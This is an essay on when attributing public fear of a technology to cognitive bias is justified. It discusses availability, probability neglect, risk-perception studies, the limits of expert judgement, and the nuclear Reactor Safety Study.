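# Debiasing arguments and technology risk: when calling a worry a bias is right, and when it is wrong

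## What a debiasing argument claims and what it must show

In a February 2020 column for Bloomberg Opinion, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that many people were more afraid of the new coronavirus than they had reason to be. He attributed the excess fear to "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is, and he advised officials to respond by talking about the odds.

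Sunstein was making a debiasing argument. Someone who makes one attributes a worry to a known error of judgement and concludes that people should discount it. Critics have responded this way to worries about nuclear power, genetically modified food, prescription opioids, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. Some of those worries were mistaken and others were not. The argument is appealing partly because it takes less work than rebutting a worry on its merits. A critic who knows some psychology can diagnose a bias in people who fear reactors without learning anything about reactors, and can use the same diagnosis on the next technology.

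The psychology is real, though, and it deserves a fair account before anyone asks how much it can prove.

### Availability, cascades and neglect

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic, and "availability bias" is the error that results when it misleads. In one study they asked 152 people whether certain consonants, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All the consonants they chose are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K there as words that begin with K. But words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", come to mind more readily than words with K in third place, such as "acknowledge". Most participants (105) picked first place for most of the letters,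 and the median guess was that first place was twice as common.

The availability heuristic usually works because, as Tversky and Kahneman noted, frequent things are generally easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example vivid, as with an overturned car by the roadside or a film about an accidental nuclear war. It can also make people complacent. In work by Robert Kates that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people living on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to worry about. People who rely on availability therefore tend to overrate the hazard in last week's news and underrate the one that has not happened yet. For a new technology, the second mistake matters at least as much as the first.

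Kahneman and Tversky described individuals. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described what happens when those individuals talk to each other. A striking event starts people talking about a belief. Those who know little about the matter reasonably take the apparent belief of others as evidence, while some people go along because they want approval or fear censure. Each repetition makes the belief easier to call to mind, which makes it seem more plausible and so more likely to be repeated. Kuran and Sunstein called this loop an availability cascade, and the activists, officials or companies who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". The idea has spread well beyond law schools. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, called it the most important idea he had met in twenty years.

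Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside an old waterway that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Local newspapers ran alarming stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours, and politicians facing elections competed to respond. Officials relocated 239 families and later ordered the relocation of some 700 more. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years on hazardous waste sites. Nearly two decades later, Kuran and Sunstein judged that nobody had shown that the waste posed a significant risk to anyone.

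They wrote that campaigns of this sort often do good by forcing attention onto long-neglected problems, and their list of movements that show striking cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights. Identifying a cascade explains how a belief spread, but true beliefs can spread that way too.

Probability neglect is a different error from availability bias, though people often confuse the two. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and barely respond to its likelihood. Availability bias leads someone to misestimate the probability, whereas someone who neglects probability may have no estimate at all, or a good one that doesn't affect what she feels or does. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which error someone is making.

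### The shock experiment

The best-known evidence for probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the bad outcome was losing $20 instead, the median answers were $1 and $18.

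When the chance was 99%, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, so they can't have thought the shock was very bad. When the chance was 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock, and who scaled that figure in proportion to the chance, would pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but the median answer was seventy times that.

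Sunstein's own survey of 83 law students gives weak evidence that the finding generalises. He asked what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold rise in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, ran a more careful test with 82 participants. Participants first put a price on avoiding each of twelve side effects of medicines, such as fever or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of medicines with different chances of different side effects, and between matching pairs of gambles in which they could lose the prices they had named instead of suffering the side effects. Their choices in the two tasks matched only 55% of the time,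 and the odds of picking the option with the smaller average loss were about twice as high for money. With money, most people's choices fitted a model that gives some weight to probability. With side effects, a much larger share than with money fitted a rule that ignores probability and avoids the worse outcome. These choices were hypothetical too.

Other results give the idea less support. *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) gave real shocks to the feet of 37 people and had them choose between a higher chance of a weaker shock and a lower chance of a stronger one. The volunteers took account of probability, and distorted it about as much as people in earlier studies had with imaginary losses of money. But the smallest chance on offer was one in six, so the study doesn't show what people do at 1%. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated a companion study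 from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper and did not reproduce its result. In the original, 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, and the kiss was more popular as a 1% chance (70%) than as a certainty (35%). Among 7,218 new participants the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock study.

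Rottenstreich and Hsee made a milder claim than probability neglect, that strong feeling makes people more sensitive to the step from impossible to possible and less sensitive to differences among intermediate probabilities. The evidence seems to support little more than that. Strong feeling can make people respond less to differences in probability, at least in what they say they would pay or choose, but the size of the effect varies a good deal from one set-up to another.

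By itself, this result shows very little about reactors or modified maize. In the laboratory the experimenter announces the probability, and everyone can see that $7 is a lot to pay to avoid a 1% risk. In a dispute about a technology, people usually disagree about the probability itself, and a critic can't accuse someone of ignoring a number that nobody has established.

A flat response doesn't show which way the error runs, either. If people will pay nearly the same to avoid a small chance of harm and a large one, they may be paying too much to avoid the small one or too little to avoid the large one. Sunstein reports a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt when told that the chance of death was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about one in a hundred. These people treated a small chance as zero, which neglects probability as much as panic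 does.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, conclude from experiments like these that people overreact to frightening hazards, provided the hazards are very unlikely. The conclusion depends on that condition, and the experiments can't show that a hazard meets it.

### From "biased" to "wrong"

Laid out in full, a debiasing argument runs like this:

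1. A bias produces this worry.
2. So the worry exceeds the risk.
3. So people may set the worry aside.

If a critic shows that a bias produced someone's worry, which is often hard to do for a particular person, the worry no longer counts as evidence of danger. If people would be just as frightened whether or not the danger were real, their fear isn't evidence either way. In probability terms, updating on evidence means multiplying the odds of a claim by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. Here that ratio is one, so the odds don't change.

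Showing that a worry comes from a bias does not show that the risk is low. Assuming it does is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by how someone came to hold it. If a man believes his house is on fire because he had a nightmare about it, the nightmare is no reason to think that the house is burning or that it isn't, so someone still has to check.

A defender of the debiasing argument can reasonably reply with a point from Tversky and Kahneman, who closed their paper by saying that even when nobody can know the true probability of a one-off event, knowing which heuristic a person used may reveal whether their judgement is likely to be too high or too low. The defender can then argue that if vivid news coverage has pushed an estimate up, it is fair to push it back down.

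It is fair to push the estimate back to where it would have been without the coverage, but that may be far from the truth. Suppose the real chance of some accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a calm person with no special knowledge would guess 1 in a million. Frightening headlines raise her guess to 1 in 100,000. Availability bias has inflated her estimate tenfold, as the critic says, but her guess is still a hundred times too low, so correcting the bias moves her further from the truth.

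To show that a worry exceeds the risk, as well as that a bias produced it, the critic needs an estimate of the risk that doesn't depend on the worrier's psychology, such as a record of past accidents, a count of illnesses or a toxicological study. For Love Canal, Kuran and Sunstein could cite follow-up studies by the state health department, which found no abnormal health trends among residents, and a 1982 Environmental Protection Agency study, which took 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of contamination. Their account of the cascade explains why so many people came to believe in a disaster, but their grounds for calling that belief mistaken came from the health and soil studies. The same cascade, with its salient event, determined organiser and frightened press, could have happened in a town that a company really had poisoned.

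A critic who has a good independent estimate hardly needs to mention bias, because he can show directly that the risk is small. The diagnosis of bias still explains why the fear persists after people have heard the figures, and it may help officials choose their words. Sunstein grants that experts have biases too, and observes that people who feel warmly towards something, as some do towards cigarettes or herbal cures, tend to overlook its dangers. The same diagnosis can therefore apply to a critic who has grown fond of a technology as well as to a neighbour who dreads it.

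Showing that a worry is exaggerated does not show that it may be set aside. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 when it is 1 in 100 has exaggerated tenfold, but 1 in 100 may still be far too high to accept. The number of people exposed also matters. Sunstein says a risk of 1 in 500,000 is hardly worth one person's attention but deserves a good deal of a regulator's attention if 200 million people face it. The expected number of people harmed would then be 400.

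### Probability, weight and policy

The simplest way to compare risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When a critic calls a worried person biased, it helps to separate three things he might be disputing: the probability she assigns, the weight she gives to the outcome, and the policy she wants.

Two neighbours live below a dam, and both think it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year. One believes that the sirens would sound in time and about 100 people would die, so his expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year. The other thinks that a failure at night would kill 20,000, so hers is 2 deaths a year. If the town has money either to strengthen the dam or to rebuild a road junction where one person dies each year, he should vote for the junction and she should vote for the dam. They agree on the probability, and neither has neglected it.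 Telling her that people overrate vivid disasters would not address their disagreement, which is about how many people would escape. Testing the sirens could help resolve it.

They might agree on the 20,000 and still disagree about which risk is worse. Suppose the junction killed two people a year, so that the expected losses were equal. She could still hold that losing a whole town in one night is worse than losing the same number of people two at a time over ten thousand years. That is a value judgement, and experiments on electric shocks can't show whether it is correct. Sunstein leaves some room for such judgements. He accepts that people may reasonably care whether a death involves special suffering, or whether a risk falls mainly on the poor, though he thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between the public and experts. He also concedes that where nobody can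 assign a probability at all, people might do well to focus on the worst case. This is a large concession for new technologies, because good frequency data seldom exist for them and the analysis behind an estimate may itself be wrong.

A critic can also object to the remedy without disputing the worrier's beliefs. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong rule that regulators must act against any possible harm, even one that nobody has shown to be likely. He argues that the rule forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. One can accept this objection however likely the harm turns out to be.

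The same goes for particular precautions. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think such trips almost certainly raised the overall risk of death. Even if the drivers had judged the odds of being shot correctly, the trip would still have been a bad idea because of the extra miles on the road.

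## How accurate ordinary people and experts are about risk

Debiasing arguments usually rely on the claim that the public misjudges risks while experts get them roughly right. Sunstein wrote in 2002 that people don't know which risks cause many deaths and which cause few, and that they make "huge blunders". Much of the evidence for his view comes from experiments that a group of psychologists ran in Eugene, Oregon, in the 1970s.

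### Guessing how many people die of what

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave 74 students a list of 41 causes of death and asked how many Americans each one killed in a year. To give the students a sense of scale, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were about right.

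The students had a fair idea of the order. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the correlation between their average estimates and the real figures was 0.89 in the first group and 0.91 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the real figures ran from about one death a year for vitamin poisoning to about 1.7 million for all diseases together, which was also an item on the list. Over a range that wide, a student can score well by knowing little more than that botulism is rarer than cancer. The estimates themselves were often far out, as this selection shows. (The averages are geometric means, which stop one wild guess from dominating.)

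| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, group given 50,000 vehicle deaths | Average estimate, group given 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
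| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

In general, the students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave much higher estimates for some causes than for others that were about as frequent. Both groups thought floods killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed nine times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes people rated too high for their frequency were mostly sensational, such as tornadoes and murder, while those rated too low were mostly "quiet killers" such as diabetes and stroke. They suggested that availability was responsible and that press coverage contributed. Murder killed fewer people than suicide, but the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from murder as from suicide.

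Later writers often shorten this to "people overestimate dramatic risks", which overstates the finding. The students' average guess for homicide was less than half the true number. Homicide counts as "overestimated" only relative to the curve that best fitted all the guesses, which ran far below the true numbers for common causes. The students did overestimate deaths from tornadoes and floods.

The figure the students were given as a starting point also affected their estimates. Those told that there were 50,000 vehicle deaths a year overestimated lightning deaths, while those told that there were 1,000 electrocutions underestimated them. The first group generally overestimated causes of death that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that killed more. For the second group, the switch came at about 250. So whether the public appears to overestimate a particular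 rare risk can depend on which number the researcher mentions first.

Another experiment asked people which of two causes of death killed more people, and how many times more. The 111 students were right 71% of the time over 106 pairs, and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, were right 77% of the time. People usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they made some serious errors. Only about one in five picked stroke over all accidents combined, although stroke killed 85% more people.

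The researchers also tried to debias people. They told 30 students that vividness, memory and media coverage distort judgements of this kind, and asked them to resist the distortion. These students did no better than 22 others who had no warning. In a second attempt, the researchers showed students the wrong answers that earlier participants had given to 19 pairs and asked them to improve on them. Students who also read an explanation of the likely biases got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, against 52.4% for students who didn't. Pointing out availability bias made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that naming a worried public's biases may do little to correct its judgements.

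### Why the guesses go wrong

The economists Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, reanalysed the Oregon data and could not rule out that people's estimates were unbiased. They argued that information takes time and effort to gather, so people mostly learn about the risks that matter to them. A 20-year-old student, for example, has good reason to know about car crashes but little reason to know about strokes. In a follow-up survey of 50 students, Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001) found no tendency to underestimate common risks. They found a slight tendency to overestimate very rare ones, which they attributed to the fact that nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths. When a cause kills two people a year, any large error must be an overestimate.

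The students in that survey had estimated deaths in the whole population first and deaths in their own age group second. Armantier (2006) suspected that the order mattered and tested this with six groups of 35 students in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*. Students who answered only one survey made the familiar errors, even about people their own age. Those who began with the whole population gave nearly unbiased answers to the second survey. The same happened when the second survey was about people aged 40 to 44, whose risks students have no special reason to know, so they seem to have reached their second answers by adjusting their first. Benjamin and Dougan's theory still has some support, since students agreed with one another more about their own age group and ranked its risks more accurately.

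Much of this pattern may not be a bias. Tall fathers have sons who are, on average, less exceptionally tall, and the same is true of the fathers of tall sons. This is regression to the mean, which happens whenever two quantities are only loosely related. People's guesses about how many die from each cause are only loosely related to the real numbers, so the guesses will tend to be too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones, even if people have no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

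If that is right, the pattern should flip when one starts from the guesses instead of the deaths, as it does with fathers and sons. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested this with new estimates from 45 students in Berlin, and the pattern did flip. The students seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones when the analysis started from real deaths, and to do the opposite when it started from their guesses. The spread in their estimates also predicted quite well how many people would pick the wrong cause from each of the 106 pairs (a correlation of 0.84), though for 82 of the pairs it predicted more mistakes than people made.

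Noise can't explain the whole pattern, as Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge, because the two curves were not mirror images. The Oregon data also point to something more than noise. The two groups there started from different figures but misjudged the same causes in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.91 between their departures from the general trend. Random errors would not produce that agreement. Still, it is sensible for a person who knows little about botulism to guess a figure near the average for causes of death, and a critic who plots thousands of such guesses will see what looks like a bias.

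The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls that critic's mistake the "bias bias". In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he describes it as a tendency to spot biases even where there are none, and he thinks one way it arises is by mistaking random error for systematic error. He had earlier argued more broadly, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. The lethal-events studies support him on the general pattern of rare and common causes, but less so on particular causes such as floods and diabetes.

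### Acquaintances and the news

Hertwig and colleagues also compared four explanations of how people make these guesses, using 736 pairs of causes of death, cancers and infections. One was that people count cases among their own family, friends and acquaintances, and another was that they have a rough sense of the true figures, blurred towards the average. Both were off by about 20 percentage points in predicting the share of people who chose a given risk, compared with about 27 points for predictions based on how often newspapers mentioned a risk.

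Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared how well people's judgments of risk are predicted by the deaths they can recall and by dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. They tested 85 students in Basel on the 41 causes of death from the Oregon study. The students judged which of two causes killed more people. In pairs where both recall and dread gave a prediction, deaths in the students' own social circles predicted 81.5% of their choices and dread predicted 76.7%. Deaths they remembered from news, films and novels did not improve the predictions once the researchers accounted for the other two factors. When the students said how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death, dread predicted their answers about as well as deaths in their own circles did.

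These results are fairly reassuring about everyday risks, because deaths in one's own circle are a decent guide to deaths in the country. They are less reassuring about new technologies, because someone thinking about a reactor accident has no cases among her friends to count. Even for the ordinary causes of death on the Oregon list, students' recollections distinguished between the two risks in only 29% of pairs, because most people know nobody who died of most causes. About a third of the students behaved as if they relied on dread when their own experience didn't help.

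The press distorts risks, but its influence on people's estimates is much less certain. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the Oregon data and the studies from Berlin and Basel, the only other two he found that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes. In all three, dramatic causes such as homicide and fire got more coverage than their frequency warranted, but people's estimates followed the same pattern only in the Oregon data. When he pooled the three, the evidence favoured "no difference" between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. Most of the other studies he found, which had measured only estimates, showed no difference either.

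Pachur worked on both of the newer studies, which used small groups of students. He compared how people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors in the numbers that didn't change the order. But the 1978 result, which textbooks repeat, was only moderately strong on his test. A critic who tells someone that she overrates a danger because the news covers it heavily is relying on a link that later studies mostly failed to find. Pachur adds that the media may still affect how worried people are, which is different from how many deaths they would guess.

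### Thirty technologies

That difference between worry and death counts is the main finding of another set of studies from the Oregon group. In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked people to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. The participants were students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and professional club, and 15 risk assessment professionals. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky.

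The students and the League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list. The club members ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts ranked surgery, X-rays and swimming higher than the public did.

The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings tracked those estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. These results seem to show that only the experts knew the facts.

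But the researchers had also asked people to estimate the deaths directly. Lay people thought that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they rated it among the riskiest, so they can't have been rating yearly deaths.

The researchers next asked how many times more deaths there would be if the coming year were disastrous. Multiplying that answer by a person's estimate for an average year gives the death toll they expect in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The *Reactor Safety Study*, the US government's assessment at the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and that the odds of such an accident were about 1 in 2,000,000 a year for a country with 100 reactors.

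The lay groups were responding largely to catastrophic potential, meaning how many people a technology could harm in one event rather than in an average year. They also saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all the researchers' nine scales, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and deadliness and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine scales predicted the experts' ratings.

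This matters for debiasing arguments because the two sides meant different things by "risk." A critic who tells a League member that reactors kill hardly anyone in a typical year is telling her something she already believes. She worries about an unusually bad year, so to answer her he would have to show that such a year is less likely, or less deadly, than she thinks.

An accident that killed 100,000 people would add 0.05 deaths to the expected yearly toll if its odds were 1 in 2,000,000 a year, and 10 deaths if they were 1 in 10,000. A few years without an accident aren't enough to show which odds are right, so a person who worries and a person who doesn't may agree on how many people have died so far and still reasonably differ by a factor of 200 in their estimates of the risk.

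The low correlation between lay risk ratings and yearly deaths, which critics often cite as evidence of public ignorance, does not show that the public was ignorant of the yearly deaths. The lay groups may still have been seriously mistaken about what a reactor accident can do when they expected 100,000 deaths, and the experts may have been right to treat such an accident as too unlikely to matter. Catastrophic potential also does not fully explain the lay ratings, since disasters play little part in most of the 30 items.

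### How much better the experts are

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002), called the contrast between the experts and everyone else an urban legend. He pointed out that it rested on those 15 people, who included a lawyer and an economist, and that none of them could have been an expert on all 30 items. In his own surveys, specialists' judgements depended on much the same factors as the public's, though specialists tended to see less risk in their own field.

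Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social background, which affects risk judgements regardless of expertise. For example, Hakes and Viscusi (2003), in *Dead Reckoning*, found that better educated people have more accurate beliefs about causes of death, so part of any gap between scientists and the public may be due to education rather than expertise.

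Toxicologists clearly know more about poisons than most people do. But Rowe and Wright argue that researchers had assumed the superiority of experts' risk judgments more often than they had tested it. The studies had mostly compared rankings of hazards, and a ranking doesn't show whether a specialist's estimate of the risk of a rare accident is accurate.

Experts can also be overconfident. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed, and to give a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The researchers then built the embankment up until it failed, and none of the seven ranges contained the true height. If the engineers had been well calibrated, meaning that their 50% ranges were right half the time,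 and their errors had been independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time.

Weather forecasters do much better. When American forecasters in the 1970s gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained roughly 30% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained. Someone who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown or a dam failure may go a whole career without learning whether the estimate was accurate. So expert estimates deserve the most trust where accidents are common enough for experts to learn from them, but people often make debiasing arguments about much rarer events.

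### Driving after September 2001

The strongest evidence that dread does harm is the rise in American road deaths after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many people avoided flying, and some of them drove instead, which is more dangerous mile for mile. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years and estimated that 353 more people had died than expected. That is more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the estimate to a full year and arrived at about 1,500 extra deaths.

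Other researchers got very different numbers. Sivak and Flannagan (2004) put the extra deaths in the same three months at 1,018. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and time trends, and estimated 327 a month in late 2001, nearly the same total. They thought the final toll might be as high as 2,300. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, applied a stricter statistical test to Gigerenzer's data and found no significant national rise in miles driven or deaths. But they found a rise in deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress from being close to the attacks had made people drive worse.

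The estimates vary so much partly because the effect is small next to the normal toll. About 10,000 Americans died on the roads in an ordinary three-month period at the time, so 353 extra deaths would be a rise of 3 or 4%, and the estimate depends heavily on how one calculates the number of deaths that would have happened anyway. Fear is also hard to separate from other reasons for avoiding airports, such as longer queues. Some people probably did die because they or others drove instead of flying, but nobody has a firm count.

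People who switched to driving after the attacks of September 2001 probably overestimated the danger of flying. Sivak and Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month for flying to become as dangerous as driving the same distance on rural interstate highways. Nobody had good grounds to expect that. A debiasing argument needs an independent estimate like this one, and the conclusion would hold even if estimates of the chance of further attacks were far off.

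### Findings that an industry paid for

Research on how ordinary people misjudge risk is useful to companies whose products frighten people, and some of these companies have paid for it. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), the economist Kip Viscusi used a 1985 telephone survey of more than 3,000 Americans, which tobacco industry lawyers had commissioned. On average, respondents guessed that 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked, and smokers guessed 37. Viscusi put the true figure between 5 and 10. He concluded that people, including smokers, overestimate the danger and smoke less as a result.

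That suited cigarette companies, which can argue in court that their customers knew the danger and even overestimated it. In several papers, including *Cigarette Smokers: Rational Actors or Rational Fools?* (2001), Slovic argued in reply that people can know that smoking makes many smokers ill and still misjudge their own risk. Many young smokers expected to quit before smoking harmed them, and underestimated how hard quitting would be. In one survey, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start again if they had their lives over.

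Smoking kills in other ways besides lung cancer. In a fifty-year study of male British doctors, published in 2004, smoking killed about half of those who kept it up. A smoker who told Viscusi's interviewers that 43 smokers in 100 would get lung cancer greatly overestimated that risk, but her figure was close to her chance of dying from smoking if she didn't quit. Viscusi's finding is accurate for the question in his survey, but it doesn't show that smokers had weighed the risk properly or that they feared smoking too much.

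In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*. While appealing, Exxon funded research on how juries set such amounts. Sunstein, Viscusi and three co-authors collected experiments with mock juries in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (2002). They reported that people largely agree on how outrageous a company's conduct is but set erratic dollar amounts to punish it, and that jurors rely too much on hindsight when judging past decisions.

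The case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008, after a lower court had halved the award. In a footnote, the justices noted that Exxon had funded part of the mock-jury research and wrote "we decline to rely on it". Exxon's funding doesn't make the findings false, just as a bias doesn't make a fear groundless, but it was a good reason to look for other evidence. The justices instead compared punitive and compensatory awards in other cases, and on that basis cut the damages to about $500 million.

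## Nuclear power: right about deaths, wrong about the frequency of accidents

An official estimate of the danger from nuclear power has existed since 1975, and reactors have since run for long enough to test it.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, badly wanted such an estimate. In 1957 its researchers had calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update, for larger reactors, put the worst case at perhaps 45,000, and the AEC kept it from the public until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. Officials put the odds of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces that number to a poll of experts. For one kind of accident, in which the emergency shutdown fails when a reactor needs it, General Electric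 put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Some engineers had already turned to psychological explanations. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the wartime bomb project, argued in 1969 that too much caution among nuclear experts had bred a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", and wanted to win the public over by comparing reactors with everyday risks. Three years later the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out the odds of an accident properly. By the time his team finished, Congress had abolished the AEC, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result.

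### Building a probability out of parts

Rasmussen's team had too little operating experience to estimate directly how often reactors would melt down. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), American commercial reactors of the type in question had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year) without melting any fuel. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If every reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of melting fuel each year, 200 reactor-years would still pass without a melt about 13% of the time. So the team calculated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, for which records existed.

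They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works, for example whether the emergency pumps start and whether the building holds in the radioactivity. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage, and its probability is the chance of the first failure multiplied by the chance of each branch along the way. They estimated the chances at the branches with fault trees. A fault tree starts from a failed system, such as pumps that deliver no water, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause the failure.

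In a made-up example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, so a burst pipe with no working pump happens once in 10 million reactor-years. If something such as a fire in the pumps' power cables also knocks out both together 1 time in 1,000, that accident becomes about eleven times as likely, though neither pump is noticeably less reliable. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to one event a common-cause failure, and a fault tree's estimate can depend heavily on how well its makers have anticipated such failures.

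Rasmussen's team added up thousands of such sequences and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, the country could expect a meltdown about once in 200 years. This was much worse than the AEC had expected. Wellock writes that the 1974 draft, which put the odds at one in 17,000, ended regulators' reliance on the one-in-a-million figure. The team also found that the danger came mostly from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, whereas regulators had prepared mainly for the sudden rupture of a very large pipe.

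The consequences looked mild, however. The team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data, and concluded that a typical meltdown would kill nobody outside the plant because the building would hold in most of the radioactivity. They estimated a one in a million chance each year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more. The executive summary gave the same odds for a meteorite killing that many people in an American town. By the team's estimate, someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. The summary gave the uncertainty in these probabilities as a factor of five either way.

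The meteorite comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, as stated in a footnote. Another table in the same summary showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 cancers a year among the people exposed, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 over thirty years. The comparison included none of these cancers.

### The regulator takes back its endorsement

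After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. However, the reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

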